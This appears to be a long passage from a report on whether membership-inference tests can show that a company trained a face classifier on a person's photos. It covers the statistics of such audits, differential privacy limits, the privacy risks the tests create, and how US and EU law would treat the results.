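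In one experiment with a limit of 5%, 4.9% of the flags were wrong, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. But with a limit of 10%, Liu and colleagues' method identified only 0.5% to 6% of the members on a standard text benchmark, depending on the model and the score. The unadjusted procedure identified 0.2% to 1.7%. The adjustment would hardly help the regulator, because it lowers each p-value by only about 1% when 99% of the people tested are non-members.

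A related paper, *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026), reverses the null hypothesis. It starts by assuming that each model was trained on a test question and looks for questions that are safe for comparing several models. An error there means clearing a question that a model has seen.

Niu and colleagues' November 2026 study is the closest to Ana's case, because it combines evidence from passages into a decision about a document, much as an auditor combines photos into a decision about a person. It works like this:

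1. The auditor splits each document into passages and calculates several membership scores for each passage. A formula fitted to some documents whose status is known merges these into one score.
2. The auditor ranks each passage among passages from non-member documents to get a p-value, and merges a document's p-values with the Cauchy rule.
3. The auditor ranks the document's merged score among the merged scores of *whole* non-member documents. This gives a p-value for the document.
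4. The auditor applies Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to the documents.

Step 3 allows for the correlation between a document's passages, because the comparison documents' passages are correlated too.

The researchers first audited Pythia-6.9B, a language model with public training data, using eight passages from each scientific paper. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Cauchy rule detected 15.6% of member papers and a plain average detected 7.4%. The 15.6% is almost the same as the detection rate assumed for Ana, so the following results give some idea of what a regulator could expect. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the procedure identified fewer than 10% of the members when half of the papers were members, and 11% to 13% when all of them were.

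It did far better on medical questions and answers that the researchers had used to fine-tune another model, or train it further for a particular purpose. It identified about 75% of members when half of the records were members, and over 90% when the share was higher. The model had trained on those records twice, shortly before the audit. For synthetic web text that a third model had trained on ten times, it identified fewer than 1 in 3 members.

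The share of wrong flags stayed under 10% in all the main experiments. It rose above 10% when the researchers filled the comparison group with unusually long medical answers and only a tenth of the tested records were members. They never tested a smaller share of members, and the regulator's share is 1%.

### Photos within people

If a regulator ran the procedure on all 200,000 photos without first combining each person's photos, the procedure would limit the share of photos flagged by mistake, which can be very different from the share of people flagged by mistake. Suppose it flags 100 photos, 90 of them correctly. If those 90 belong to five members and the other 10 each belong to a different non-member, then 10 of the 15 people on the list are there by mistake.

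Pooling the comparison photos also makes the p-values look more precise than they are, because photos of the same person are not independent. If 300 non-members with 20 photos each are treated as 6,000 independent photos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6,001. Suppose that one non-member in 500 has a camera that makes the classifier unusually confident, so that all 20 of their photos outscore everyone else's. There is a 55% chance that none of the 300 has such a camera. In that case, if 10,000 non-members are tested, about 20 of them will have one, all 400 of their photos will get a p-value of 1/6,001, and the procedure will flag all 400 at a limit of 10%.

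If the 6,000 comparison photos had come from 6,000 different people, the chance of missing the camera would have been about six in a million, but the regulator has only 300 independent observations.

The simplest solution is to count each person as one observation, as Niu and colleagues do with documents. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (Lee and Ren, 2026) confirms that this is enough if the auditor only wants to make decisions about groups, such as people. The regulator would give each person a single score and rank it among 300 such scores. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/301, and the procedure would flag none of the 20 people with odd cameras because there are far too few of them.

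Lee and Ren's main method selects individual items within groups. A regulator would need it to name the photos that the company should delete, for example. Lee and Ren first show that a more careful version of the ordinary approach can still fail. This version draws one item at random from each comparison group, which makes each p-value valid on its own, and then applies Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to all the items being tested.

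Their counterexample uses groups of two. The procedure accepts a weaker p-value when a second one accompanies it, so they designed the pairs to have identical scores in exactly the range where two items together would pass and one alone would not. With 100 comparison groups and one test group, this is how often the flags were wrong:

| Limit | Actual false discovery rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
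| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 40% |

They deliberately chose a difficult example. In their more ordinary simulations, the same approach kept errors within the limit, but it is not guaranteed to do so on real photos.

The remedy replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. For one of Ana's photos, the auditor would calculate it as follows:

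1. Draw one photo at random from each of K comparison people.
2. Set a threshold using those photos and the photos of the other people being tested, but none of Ana's.
3. Count how many of the K comparison photos pass the threshold, and call this c.
4. If Ana's photo passes, its e-value is (K + 1)/(c + 1). Otherwise it is 0.

With 300 comparison people, two of whose photos pass, the e-value for Ana's photo is either 0 or 301/3, about 100. If the company didn't use her photo, it is one of 301 similar photos, three of which pass, so it has a 3 in 301 chance of an e-value of about 100, and its e-value averages 1. Leaving Ana's other photos out of step 2 prevents her photos from lowering the threshold for one another.

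The auditor finds the largest k for which the k highest e-values are all at least m/(qk), then flags those k photos. With m = 200 photos and a limit of q = 10%, 20 photos with an e-value of 100 each would just meet this threshold. The limit holds however the e-values depend on one another. The auditor can also average the e-values of Ana's photos to get a single e-value for Ana, and use it to test whether the company used at least one of her photos.

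In Lee and Ren's simulations, this method found almost as many true cases as the ordinary one. Its results depend partly on the random draw in step 1. A second version uses every comparison photo, weighting each by one divided by the number of photos the person in it has. This version is more stable but finds fewer true cases. In both versions, somebody with 200 photos counts no more than somebody with 2, and adding people to the comparison group helps more than adding photos.

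Both versions assume that a person's score is unrelated to how many photos they have. That is doubtful for faces, because people with hundreds of photos online are more likely to be public figures with professional portraits. Matching people by number of photos would reduce the problem.

Lee and Ren applied their methods to income records from California and blood pressure records from health centres, not to membership inference. None of the face audits described so far used these methods or any other that limits the false discovery rate, and the three studies on pictures and text didn't audit face models. It is therefore unknown how many people such a method would identify in a face audit.

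### One complainant or thousands of people

A regulator can use a list of mostly false positives if checking it takes little work. Suppose the regulator can search the company's training data by face. Searching for the 115 people flagged at a false positive rate of 1% would turn up 16 members, while searching for 115 people picked at random would turn up about one. The test would still miss 84 members, so the regulator couldn't tell the people it didn't flag that the company hadn't used their photos.

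A regulator who only wants to know whether the company copied photos from the social network may not need to name anyone whose photos were used. Niu and colleagues also tested whether a collection as a whole scored differently from known non-members. With 100 scientific papers, half of them members, this test detected the developer's use of the collection almost every time, although the procedure for naming papers identified fewer than a tenth of the members. The regulator could test the network's users together in the same way. If just 1% of them were members, though, the difference would be much harder to detect.

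Ana is testing only herself, so Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure reduces to checking whether her p-value is at most q, which gives her no extra protection. The probability that a flag is correct depends on how likely it was beforehand that the company had used her photos. If that chance was 50%, perhaps because a former employee said that the company had copied half of the network's accounts, a flag raises it to 94%. If it was 1%, as for the regulator's 10,000 people, a flag raises it to only 14%.

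How Ana came to complain also matters. Suppose all 10,000 people had run the test at home, and only those with a positive result had gone to court. The company would face 115 complaints, 99 of them unfounded, and every complainant could truthfully cite the test's false positive rate of 1%. A court hearing Ana's case alone would need to ask whether she suspected the company before she took the test, and how many other people had taken it.

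## What the audit reveals, and what privacy protection hides from it

Any method that helps Ana's auditor check whether the company trained on her photos also helps a stranger who has photos of her, because the classifier returns the same probabilities whoever submits a photo. How much the stranger learns depends on where the training photos came from.

Suppose an HIV clinic trains a classifier on its patients' faces to track the loss of facial fat that some older HIV drugs cause. An employer who learns that Ben's photos were in the training set learns that he probably has HIV, even though the classifier's output is unrelated to his diagnosis. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives the similar example of a model trained only on cancer patients. Membership in the training set of a model trained on police photos could likewise reveal an arrest.

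Ana's gender classifier is at the other extreme. If the company copied a million photos from a public social network, membership reveals only that Ana had a photo there. The stranger took the probe photos from her profile, so they probably knew that already. The result still matters to Ana, because she is complaining about the copying itself.

Sensitive training sets are often small, and the cluster test for face recognition worked far better on small sets than on large ones. Medical models can also reveal a lot about who was in their training data. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 small classifiers on embeddings of chest X-rays, each using a random half of 10,500 patients. Against the most exposed type of classifier, LiRA had an AUC of 0.907 and detected 12.4% of member records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its AUC was only 0.694 against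 a simpler classifier that made diagnoses just as well, so a clinic could reduce the risk by using the simpler one. An outsider would get worse results, because the researchers trained their reference models on data from the same collection of patients.

The stranger may be able to run the audit with a new photo of Ben instead of one from the training set. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifted a model's predictions for the same patient's later records, including some from after the patient's health had changed.

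The stranger's evidence can still be weak. Suppose one person in 1,000 in Ben's town attends the clinic, and the test has a 16% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. A flag then raises the chance that Ben is a patient to only 1.6%. But an employer who rejected everyone the test flagged would still harm Ben, and would reject about 60 non-patients for every patient.

### Are these tests a serious threat?

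Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that researchers have probably overstated the danger. In the paper's example, Alice knows a few facts about her neighbour Neil, such as his age, job and postcode, and wants to know whether his record helped to train a model. She can learn something about him with certainty only if the training data meet two conditions:

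- *Exhaustivity.* The data cover everyone in the population. Otherwise, the record Alice finds may belong to another man with the same age, job and postcode, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his.
- *Non-diversity.* All the records that match Neil agree on what Alice wants to know, such as his income.

Few training sets meet both conditions, and if the data cover everyone, Alice doesn't need a test to know that Neil is a member. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he co-wrote of attacks on classifiers. None of the attacks gave reliable results with a reasonable amount of computation on a model that was accurate and not overfitted. He concludes that developers may often not need differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

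Neil's excuse works less well for faces. Several men may share Neil's age, job and postcode, but a clear photo of Ben usually identifies only Ben. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership isn't necessarily a privacy risk, but becomes a significant one if the information the attacker supplies identifies a single person. Ben can still say that the test reacted to a lookalike or to a similar photo of somebody else, but that excuse becomes less believable as tests improve.

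Whether the exhaustivity condition holds also depends on the population considered. The clinic's training set might include all of its patients but only a tiny part of the town. Learning that someone's images were in the set would then tell the employer that the person is a patient, which the employer didn't already know.

Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a disease if everyone in the training set has it, even if the dataset doesn't record the disease. The HIV clinic and the police photos are both cases of this kind. Membership can also be revealing without making the diagnosis certain. If 90% of the clinic's patients had HIV, the employer could still infer from a reliable "member" result that the person very likely had it.

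His point about weak attacks is stronger, and most of the results for gender classifiers support it. But a test too weak to threaten Ben is usually also too weak to help Ana. She may need stronger evidence than the employer does, because she has to justify an accusation, while the employer may act on a hint.

### What the auditor has to collect

An audit also creates privacy risks of its own, because the auditor needs three kinds of data:

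- *Probe photos.* These may include photos that Ana has since deleted from her profile.
- *Identity labels.* The auditor has to know which photos show the same person. For a large collection, that usually means running face recognition on it.
- *Comparison photos.* These show people who never asked for an audit. To match them to Ana, the auditor also has to record things like their age, gender and demographic group.

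The comparison photos are the biggest problem, because an auditor investigating a company for copying faces without permission could end up copying faces without permission on a similar scale. At 20 photos per person, checking a false positive rate of 1% requires 300 strangers and 6,000 photos, and checking a rate of 0.1% requires 3,000 strangers and 60,000 photos. The regulator's 99,999 known non-members would require about two million photos.

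Reference models also need protection, since the auditor deliberately trains some of them on Ana's photos. Submitting photos to the audited model gives the company copies, and unless the company agrees to delete them, it could train its next classifier on them. Ana and the strangers might then become members because of the audit.

Nobody is an ideal holder of this data. Ana can look after her own photos, but she has no right to collect other people's. The company already has the training photos but would be investigating itself. A regulator is more independent, but if it held a database of 60,000 labelled faces, the police might want to search it. A specialist auditor could test only people who ask and can prove that the photos show them, replace names with codes, give each result only to the person concerned, and delete the photos afterwards. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical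 foundation models*, people who run membership tests are usually only recipients of data under European privacy law, unless they systematically collect or publish the results. A specialist auditor would probably do one of these, and so would be more than a recipient.

Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) faced some of these problems in *Picture the Epsilon*, a study of programs that generate faces. They got one photo collection from a third party because its original maintainers had withdrawn it, and they acknowledge that its earlier public release doesn't settle the question of consent. They plan to publish their code and overall results but no faces or embeddings. Keeping less data protects people, but it can make an audit harder to check for fairness. Their embeddings had no demographic labels, so they couldn't check whether the results differed between demographic groups.

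Marking photos before posting them avoids much of this, because the auditor then needs no photos of strangers.

### How differential privacy limits the test

A developer can limit what any membership test reveals by training with differential privacy. The usual method changes each training step as follows:

1. The program calculates how each photo in the batch would shift the model's parameters.
2. It shrinks any shift that is larger than a fixed limit.
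3. It adds up the shifts and adds random noise, scaled to that limit.
4. It updates the parameters using the noisy total.

No photo can have more than a limited effect, and the noise helps to hide that effect. Formally, take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one unit of data, such as a photo. For any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

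A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Now let D contain photo 9 and D′ be the same set without it, and let S be all the models on which the auditor's test would flag photo 9. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

This is the false positive rate that Ana's auditor found hard to measure. The limit applies to every possible test, including those that use the model's activations or marked photos.

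Suppose ε is 0.5 per photo and δ is 0. A test with a 1% false positive rate can then detect a photo used in training at most e^0.5 × 1%, or 1.65%, of the time, which is barely better than the 1% achieved by flagging photos at random.

### Protecting the person as well as the photo

That guarantee covers one photo, but the company may have used 20 of Ana's. Removing them one at a time can change the probability of a flag by a factor of e^0.5 at each step, or e^10 over all 20. Her person-level ε is therefore 20 × 0.5, or 10:

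| Photos of Ana used | Person-level ε | e^ε × 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 5 | 148% |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026% |

A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the last two limits have no effect. A companion inequality, which limits how rarely a test can miss members, caps detection at 99.996% for 20 photos, which is barely lower. The guarantee therefore no longer rules out detecting Ana, though a test might still miss her. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial data with differential privacy, warns that converting a guarantee for single records into one for people can give a loose bound.

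To protect Ana, the developer has to treat all her photos as one unit. With a person-level ε of 0.5, the limit is 1.65% however many of her photos the company used. The guide recommends protecting whole people, or larger units, whenever possible. It describes an ε below 10 as reasonable and below 1 as strong, but even at person level, an ε of 10 would allow almost perfect detection. A company's statement that it "uses differential privacy" therefore means little unless the company also gives ε and the unit.

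Person-level protection requires the company to know which photos show the same person. According to the guide, real datasets almost never have perfect identity labels. If a gender classifier was trained without names, the company might have to run face recognition on everyone in the training set to protect them. Mistakes in matching photos to people would weaken the guarantee. If the company treated Ana's photos as belonging to two people, her real ε would be 1 instead of 0.5.

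Group photos belong to more than one person. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, handle such records by choosing a subset of the data that limits how many times each person appears. A photo of Ana and her sister would count towards both of their limits. The researchers didn't test this on photos, but in most of their experiments a simple greedy method chose subsets that worked about as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods.

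Privacy protection can also make a model less accurate. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained gender classifiers on small greyscale versions of UTKFace photos. Accuracy was about 86% without differential privacy, 87% with an ε of 10 and 82% with an ε of 1. Those guarantees protected each photo separately, and protecting all of a person's photos together would normally require more noise or fewer photos of each person. In *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026), a study of protest photos, training an image generator with differential privacy gave the strongest resistance to membership inference, but the images were worse and less useful.

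The same protection would hide the company's conduct from Ana. If the company trained on all 20 of her photos with a person-level ε of 0.5, she would learn almost nothing from a negative audit result. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model, but it doesn't stop a company from copying photos, and a company might adopt it to avoid being caught. Somebody would need permission to search the training data to give Ana an answer while still protecting Ben from his employer.

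### Checking a privacy guarantee

An auditor can also use the inequality in reverse to check a company's claim. With δ at 0,

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate).

If a test really detected 16% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, ε would have to be at least ln 16, or about 2.77, so a company that claimed a person-level ε of 0.5 would be wrong.

But the auditor only has estimates of those rates, and Zareian Jahromi and colleagues showed in August 2026 how misleading those estimates can be. They studied identity-level privacy for programs that transform a face image, testing whether someone who sees the embedding of one released image can tell which of two people it came from. This guarantee differs from one for a classifier's training data, but the statistical problem is similar.

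The first simulation used 400 identities with known amounts of noise, so the true ε was known. When the true ε was zero, putting the observed error rates straight into the formulas still gave an infinite ε in 62% of comparisons. This happens when a small sample contains no errors of one kind, so the formula divides by zero.

They solved this by choosing the pairs of people, the classifier and the threshold using one part of the data, then testing them once on the rest. They also replaced each observed error rate with the highest rate still plausible given the sample size. The result is a certificate, a value that ε exceeds at a stated confidence level.

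The certificates were valid but mostly uninformative. In the simulations with 100 samples per identity, the true ε had to reach 16 with one type of noise and 128 with another before at least half the pairs got a certificate above zero. With 30 samples, it had to reach 64 and 256.

The researchers then tested two real face generators, neither of which is claimed to offer this kind of privacy. All 20 certificates for one photo collection were above zero, and 15 were above 1. All 20 for the other, which had only 9 or 10 test images per person, were zero, even though the classifier made no mistakes on 11 of those pairs. Even a perfect score on 30 images of each person certified an ε of only 1.28.

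A certificate of zero therefore doesn't show that a system is private. Ana's 20 photos would be far too few to check a guarantee about training. An auditor would need many people whose membership in the training data is known, or many models trained with and without the same person.

### Who is easier to detect

Some people are more exposed to these tests than others. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) tested a network that sorted face photos into 22 combinations of race and gender. The attack was right about this share of photos:

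| Photos | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| White people | 62.8% |
| Racial minorities | 89.9% |
| Men | 68.2% |
| Women | 76.9% |

Women made up less than a quarter of the training data. When a network has few similar photos to learn from, it tends to memorise the ones it has and do badly on new ones. Its mistakes on new photos also make non-members easier to recognise, so part of the 89.9% may come from correct "non-member" verdicts, which usually reveal less than "member" verdicts.

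Yang and colleagues found much smaller differences in their gender classifiers. They measured exposure as twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores zero. The gap between the most and least exposed of five ethnic groups was 1.75 percentage points, equivalent to less than one point of attack accuracy. Differential privacy reduced the gap to 1.19 points with an ε of 10 and 0.24 with an ε of 1. At an ε of 10, setting stricter limits for groups that had more influence on training reduced the gap to 0.74 points but lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two points. The 2019 study used a different task and attack, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from gender classifiers having only two labels.

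Small groups are also harder to measure. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) tested a method that picks the best threshold for each group after seeing the results. The model they tested it on ignored its training data, so the true exposure was zero, but the method still gave a group of 50 records an apparent exposure of about 4%. Yang and colleagues picked the best threshold for each photo, which probably overstated exposure too. But they tested every photo the same number of times, so this shouldn't have made small groups look more exposed.

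With more reliable methods, Kulynych and colleagues still found real differences in models trained on census and hospital records, often involving smaller groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found that the smallest groups were the most exposed, even after developers adjusted the models to treat groups more fairly.

How unusual a person is may affect their exposure more than their demographic group does. In Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray study, a patient's exposure could hardly be predicted from how strongly the embeddings encoded their age, sex or race, and removing much of this information didn't reduce exposure. Patients with more findings or unusual X-rays were easier to detect. Patients with more images also seemed more exposed, but mostly because the researchers had used each patient's highest score. For most of the models, the effect largely disappeared when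 the researchers used the average score or one random image.

If the same holds for faces, somebody who looks unlike most people in the training set is at greater risk from a stranger's test, but also has a better chance of proving that a company used their photos. Their auditor would have more trouble finding suitable comparison photos, because finding 300 matched strangers in a small community could mean collecting photos of a large share of the people in it. Kulynych and colleagues warn of a similar problem for regulators, who may not have enough records from minority groups to measure those groups' exposure reliably.

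## What a finding can prove against a developer

Whether people can show that a company used their photos is already disputed in court. On September 4, 2026, two parents and their children sued Meta in a federal court in Illinois. According to their law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, a face recognition system for its smart glasses, and to train image generators including Emu and Muse Image. The families also accuse Meta of extracting and storing biometric data from the photos. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose image users have uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since September 2021.

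The parents suing Meta mainly claim that it broke Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) by failing to give written notice, get written consent or publish a policy on how long it keeps biometric data. They also rely on California's privacy law and its right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of a person's likeness. For every violation, they want $1,000 if Meta was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

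Meta calls the lawsuit meritless. It says it hasn't shipped NameTag to consumers and has been open about using public social media data to improve its AI products, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026). In November, Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs can't show it used their specific photos and that it is exempt from BIPA because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The motion still appears to be undecided.

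BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, along with their affiliates. If Meta wins on that exemption, the BIPA claims fail however good the evidence is. A membership audit could help answer only the argument about specific photos.

Amazon and its subsidiary Ring made a similar argument in September, when they asked a court to dismiss a case about Familiar Faces, a feature that recognises visitors on Ring's cameras. They say the plaintiffs haven't shown that the system processed their faces (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). Samsung won on a related point when the appeals court that covers Illinois upheld the dismissal of a case against it because phone and tablet users hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*).

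The families suing Meta couldn't easily run an audit themselves. The public can't query NameTag, and the image generators return pictures rather than the probabilities that most of the tests in this report use. The families would probably need a court to order Meta to let an expert access the models, or to hand over its records.

### Four things a claimant may need to show

"They used my photos" can mean several things, and different laws require proof of different ones:

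| What the company did | Evidence that would show it | What a positive audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the photos | Download logs, supplier contracts, the files | Indirect support |
| Made a face template | Software, stored templates | Little or nothing |
| Trained on the photos | The dataset, training records | Direct support |
| Caused harm | Evidence about the person's life or losses | Nothing |

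A company can't train on photos it never had, so evidence that it trained on a person's photos is also evidence that it collected them. But this evidence doesn't show where the company got them. The company might have copied them from the person's social network, bought them from a supplier or downloaded them in a public dataset. Meta's collection of photos is hardly in dispute because users uploaded them to its own services.

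A face template is a set of numbers for recognising someone, such as a stored embedding. Training a face recognition model on Ana's photos involves computing an embedding of each one, at least briefly. A positive audit of such a model therefore suggests that the company's software once computed embeddings of her face, but not that the company kept them or linked them to her name. A positive audit of a gender classifier doesn't show even that such embeddings were computed, because the classifier may never compute anything that could identify her.

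A negative membership audit wouldn't disprove the families' claim about faceprints. NameTag is said to compare faces seen through the glasses with faceprints stored on the wearer's phone. Meta could have made a person's faceprint without training on their photos, and the audit would then correctly come out negative.

An audit can't show when the training happened, only that it happened before the company released the model. This could matter because claims under BIPA have a five-year time limit.

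### How strong the evidence has to be

In American courts, plaintiffs in civil cases only have to make plausible allegations to survive a motion to dismiss. To win, they generally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose other evidence gives a 10% chance that the company trained on all 20 of Ana's photos and a 90% chance that it used none. A positive result from the averaging test would raise the 10% to 64%, so even a weak test could change the outcome of a civil case.

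The company would challenge the test's 1% false positive rate. Federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit an expert's use of it. An ordinary audit is vulnerable to this challenge because the auditor can't observe how the company's model would have behaved without Ana's photos. A test on photos she had marked at random before posting would provide much stronger evidence, because its false positive rate would follow from her own random choice.

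### Illinois's biometric privacy act

BIPA, which Illinois passed in 2008, doesn't mention training. It covers two kinds of data:

- *Biometric identifiers* include fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. The definition excludes photographs.
- *Biometric information* is information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone.

Before collecting either kind of data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A company that holds such data must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them.

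Copying Ana's photo or training on it breaks BIPA only if the company made a scan of her face geometry in the process. Courts have generally accepted that such a scan can come from a photo, even though BIPA excludes photos themselves.

An earlier case against Meta shows how hard this can be to prove. Clayton Zellmer sued on behalf of people in Illinois who had no Facebook account but appeared in photos that others had uploaded, much like Ana in her friend's wedding album. Courthouse News reported that the judge would let the case go to trial, but that the plaintiffs would have to prove that Meta had scanned and mapped their faces. The judge had rejected their claim about consent, leaving only the one about a written policy, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

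Meta eventually won that case in 2024, when the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Facebook's "face signatures" of non-users fell outside BIPA because they couldn't identify anyone. Judges are still working out how to apply that idea. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that in June 2026 a California judge let a claim about voice recordings continue because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that could identify the speaker.

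This is a serious obstacle to a BIPA claim over a gender classifier. The classifier outputs "female" or "male" and can learn to do so without names. The company's software may locate the eyes and nose to crop each photo, but a few such points probably can't identify anyone.

A court might still let the claim proceed. In a case over Messenger filters, which add effects to people's faces in video calls, Meta said it didn't use the face data to identify anyone. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the judge let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Meta could match the scans to names from users' accounts. If the gender classifier's developer had stored face measurements next to usernames, Ana could make a similar argument.

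The Messenger case has since raised another problem for claimants, because BIPA is an Illinois law and Meta's terms of service say that California law governs its relationship with users. On May 15, 2026, the judge allowed Meta to ask the appeals court which state's law applies, according to *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026). A win for Meta could also help it against the families in the NameTag case.

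Illinois's highest court decided in 2019 that claimants can sue over a BIPA violation without proving any further harm. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. If the company made templates from all 20 of Ana's photos, she could normally recover one award, not 20, so she would gain little from proving which photos it used.

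### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers ordinary photos as well as biometric templates. A photo is personal data if somebody could identify the person in it, so collecting Ana's photos and training on them both count as processing her data, whether the model classifies gender or recognizes faces.

Ana can prove that a company trained on her photos without asking and still lose a complaint, because consent is only one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. The company may instead rely on its "legitimate interests" if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and her interests don't outweigh its own. That balance depends partly on whether she could reasonably have expected this use of her photos.

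Article 9 has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. A photo falls into this category only when a company processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. A face recognition model may well meet this definition, but a gender classifier usually won't. Explicit consent is only one of ten exceptions to the ban on processing such data. Another covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but it is doubtful that posting a holiday photo also makes a template of one's face public.

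Two other rights may be more useful to Ana than an audit. Under Article 15, she can ask the company whether it is processing her personal data, and get a copy of the data and any available information about their source. The company normally has a month to answer, or up to three months for complex requests. Under Article 17, she can demand that the company erase her data in some situations, such as when it processed the data unlawfully.

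But the company may not know which photos show Ana, particularly if its training set has no names. Under Article 11, a company doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify somebody. Ana can supply it herself by sending photos. The company might then have to run face recognition on everyone in the dataset to find her, which would itself be biometric processing and need its own justification.

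The gap is bigger if the company deleted its training photos after training. It could then truthfully answer that it holds no photos of Ana. Whether it still holds her data would depend on whether the trained model itself contains personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or get such data by querying it. The Board says regulators can examine, among other things, how well a model resists membership inference.

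An audit could therefore help Ana show that a model isn't anonymous. But a developer could use the same research in its defence, because a test that detects 1.4% of training photos at a false positive rate of 0.1% may suggest that the model reveals very little about most people.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose fines or restrictions, or order the developer to erase some of the data. According to the Board, they may even order the developer to erase the entire dataset or the model itself, where that is proportionate. To get compensation, Ana would also have to prove material or non-material damage, because the EU's highest court decided in 2023 that a GDPR violation isn't enough by itself.

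The rules may change under amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The original proposal would add an explicit statement to the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they train AI.

### The EU's ban on face scraping

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. "Untargeted" means collecting as many faces as possible instead of looking for particular people.

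The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but didn't weaken this ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists two new bans, one on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on December 2. The guide lists ten banned practices in total, while the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine because it combines the two new ones.

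Even if Ana proved that a company trained on her photos, she would still need to show how it collected them and what the database was for before she could prove that it broke the scraping ban. The ban covers only face recognition databases, and a database for training a gender classifier probably isn't one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude databases used only to train or test a model if nobody in them is identified, so the ban might not cover some face recognition training sets either.

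A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics, including race, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, but not gender.

A gender classifier may still be high-risk under the AI Act, because the high-risk list includes systems that use biometric data to sort people into sensitive or protected categories. The developer would then have to document its training data, and regulators could demand access to the dataset when they needed it. The documentation and access would help Ana much more than querying the classifier.

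However, the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the duties for this kind of system from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so she will have to wait. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until the developer significantly changes their design. A company could therefore keep selling an old classifier for years without meeting the new duties.

This table sums up how the laws probably treat the two kinds of model:

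| Rule | Face recognition model | Gender classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BIPA | Applies if it involves face scans that can identify people | Doubtful |
| GDPR access and erasure | Apply to identifiable photos | Apply to identifiable photos |
| GDPR special category | Applies when the purpose is unique identification | Usually doesn't apply |
| AI Act scraping ban | Applies if the company uses AI to scrape faces for a recognition database | Probably doesn't apply |
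| AI Act high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Apply to remote identification | Probably apply |

### How either side can spoil an audit

Everything so far assumes that the probe photos and the model's answers are genuine, but in a lawsuit both sides have a reason to tamper with them.

The accuser could alter the probe photos. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) showed that changes too small to see can make a picture the model never trained on look like training data. In one example, no colour value changes by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The alterations raise the model's confidence in the correct label. Scores from LiRA, RMIA and simpler membership tests all tend to rise with that confidence, so the same alterations fool several tests at once.

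Slightly changing the pixels of an altered picture usually changes the model's loss less than doing the same to a real training picture. Gao and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. It works best with full access to the model and somewhat less well when it can only submit queries.

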